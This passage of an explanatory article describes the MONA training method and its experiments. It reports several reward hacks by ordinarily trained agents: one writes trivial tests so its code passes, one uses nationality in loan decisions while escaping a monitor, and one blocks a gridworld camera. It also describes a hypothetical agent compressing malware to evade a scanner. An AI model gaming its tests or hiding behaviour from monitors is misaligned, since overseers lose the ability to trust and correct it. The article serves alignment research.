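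After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting its own tests. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the correct answer. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program used Python's sorting function.

Agents trained with either method could also cheat in the second step alone, by writing a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty of 0.002 per character, since such programs are long. But the same penalty increases the reward the ordinary agent can get from trivial tests, because returning the list without sorting it saves eight characters, or 0.016 points.

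It is less obvious why the MONA agent wrote good tests, since a trivial test can be valid and correct and so should score as well as a thorough one. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, said that if the scores were equal, training wouldn't favor either kind, and the agent would probably keep writing more varied tests, as it did initially. He thought the main explanation was that the model scoring the tests gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, despite its instructions. He considered this realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd.

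The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. It does show that removing the later credit removes the pressure towards trivial tests. But for MONA to actively favour good behaviour, the overseer must rate the first step of a hack at least slightly worse than an honest step. If the overseer gave RIG and PREPARE the same approval, the agent's choice between them would depend on its initial habits.

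The setup was also artificial because the team told the agent that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Gemini was already good at such problems, so this left room for improvement. The team believes these instructions subtly affected what the agent tried.

In another experiment, a model trained the ordinary way learned to use applicants' nationality in loan decisions without alerting a monitor, while a model trained with MONA achieved roughly the best score possible without that information. A third experiment, with two agents bidding in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary training to make the agents collude, but the agents tried colluding and then went back to competing, as they did with MONA.

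### An agent that blocks a camera

Episodes in the gridworld experiment are longer, lasting up to 50 steps. On a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, the designer wants the agent to push one box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

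Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box. An agent that optimized one step at a time, as in MONA, also pushed in only one box. An agent with a longer optimization horizon learned to block the camera. Because the approval already contained the correct answer, the experiment tests the learning rule, not whether a real overseer could provide good approval.

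They also trained neural networks on the task with PPO, running each method ten times. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from their released data. Ordinary PPO hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

To test whether MONA had succeeded only because the agent never discovered the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the behaviour.

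A designer can also choose a horizon between the two extremes, counting real rewards for a few steps and using approval for what comes after. In the three-step task, counting two rewards still excludes the 100 from RIG, while counting three includes it. In a version of the gridworld where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe when the hack took more steps. But a designer doesn't normally know how many steps a hack would take, so the horizon has to be a cautious guess.

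### Noisy approval and approval from outcomes

Approval doesn't have to be accurate. If PREPARE has an approval of 5 and GRAB has 0, the agent still prepares unless errors shift the comparison by more than 4. In the gridworld, adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent fail at the task more often. Even with large errors, though, the agent could still perform well without hacking when given a somewhat longer horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval.

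How the overseer determines the approval matters more. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model completed each episode, and the result served as the approval for the agent's first step. Although the optimization was still myopic, the agent again learned a multi-step hack, conveying nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each of them to RIG.

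| How the overseer judges an action | Does RIG get approval? |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only if it would help their own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Only if they see a use for it |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Yes, if the predictor foresees the 100 |
| Finishes the episode themselves, perhaps in a simulator | Yes, if they collect without noticing the tampering |
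| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Yes, if the simulator includes the counter |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the return | Yes |

The last method recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, because with a discount factor of zero and the full return as approval, each action gets the same credit as in REINFORCE. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments.

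In the comments on the blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, suggested one exception for agents that operate a computer. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and would prevent simple mistakes.

### What MONA gives up

MONA can't distinguish good strategies from harmful ones if the overseer doesn't understand them. If the overseer doesn't know what PREPARE is for and gives it no approval, the agent grabs and earns 1 instead of 5. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to experts at first but later proved brilliant. MONA would struggle to teach such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance.

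They accept this drawback for systems far more capable than people, where an opaque strategy could do great harm. They also argue that the agent can still surpass its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, and the agent can explain its ideas before the overseer rates them. But explanations give the agent another way to mislead the overseer within a single step.

A commenter on the blog post asked whether a MONA agent would do better than letting the overseer choose each action. Shah replied that the agents' true performance had improved during training in both language-model experiments. In the programming experiment, however, the agent had been told to program badly and the overseer hadn't, so the overseer started out stronger. The team didn't test the overseer acting alone.

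The method also depends on step size, because preventing multi-step hacks isn't enough if a single step can do serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which an action could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, since one step offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. They call this argument pragmatic, and it weakens as agents learn to do more in one step.

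Myopic training doesn't remove long-term aims that a model acquired elsewhere, for example from imitating people. Such a model might choose an action because it commits the model to a later course that serves those aims. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah attribute this concern largely to Ngo's earlier case against myopic training. They consider it reasonable but don't think the problem will necessarily happen. An agent might also carry out a multi-step hack by accident, because every step happens to look good to the overseer. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

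### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended better monitoring first. Developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm, so MONA would reduce performance for little benefit.

The paper makes an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Suppose an agent learns to make money by sending malicious software, and a scanner catches the software. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code to evade it. A MONA agent has no such incentive, because compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the overseer. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria.

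Shah wrote that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped that others would test MONA on more realistic tasks. Heath's follow-up still uses the gridworld but replaces the perfect approval with a learned one. This approval is the difference between the predictions of two classifiers, one for whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour and one for whether it belongs to a hack.

In Heath's best run, the agent never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Apart from the auctions, where the results were inconclusive, neither paper tested MONA on a language-model task with more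 than two steps.
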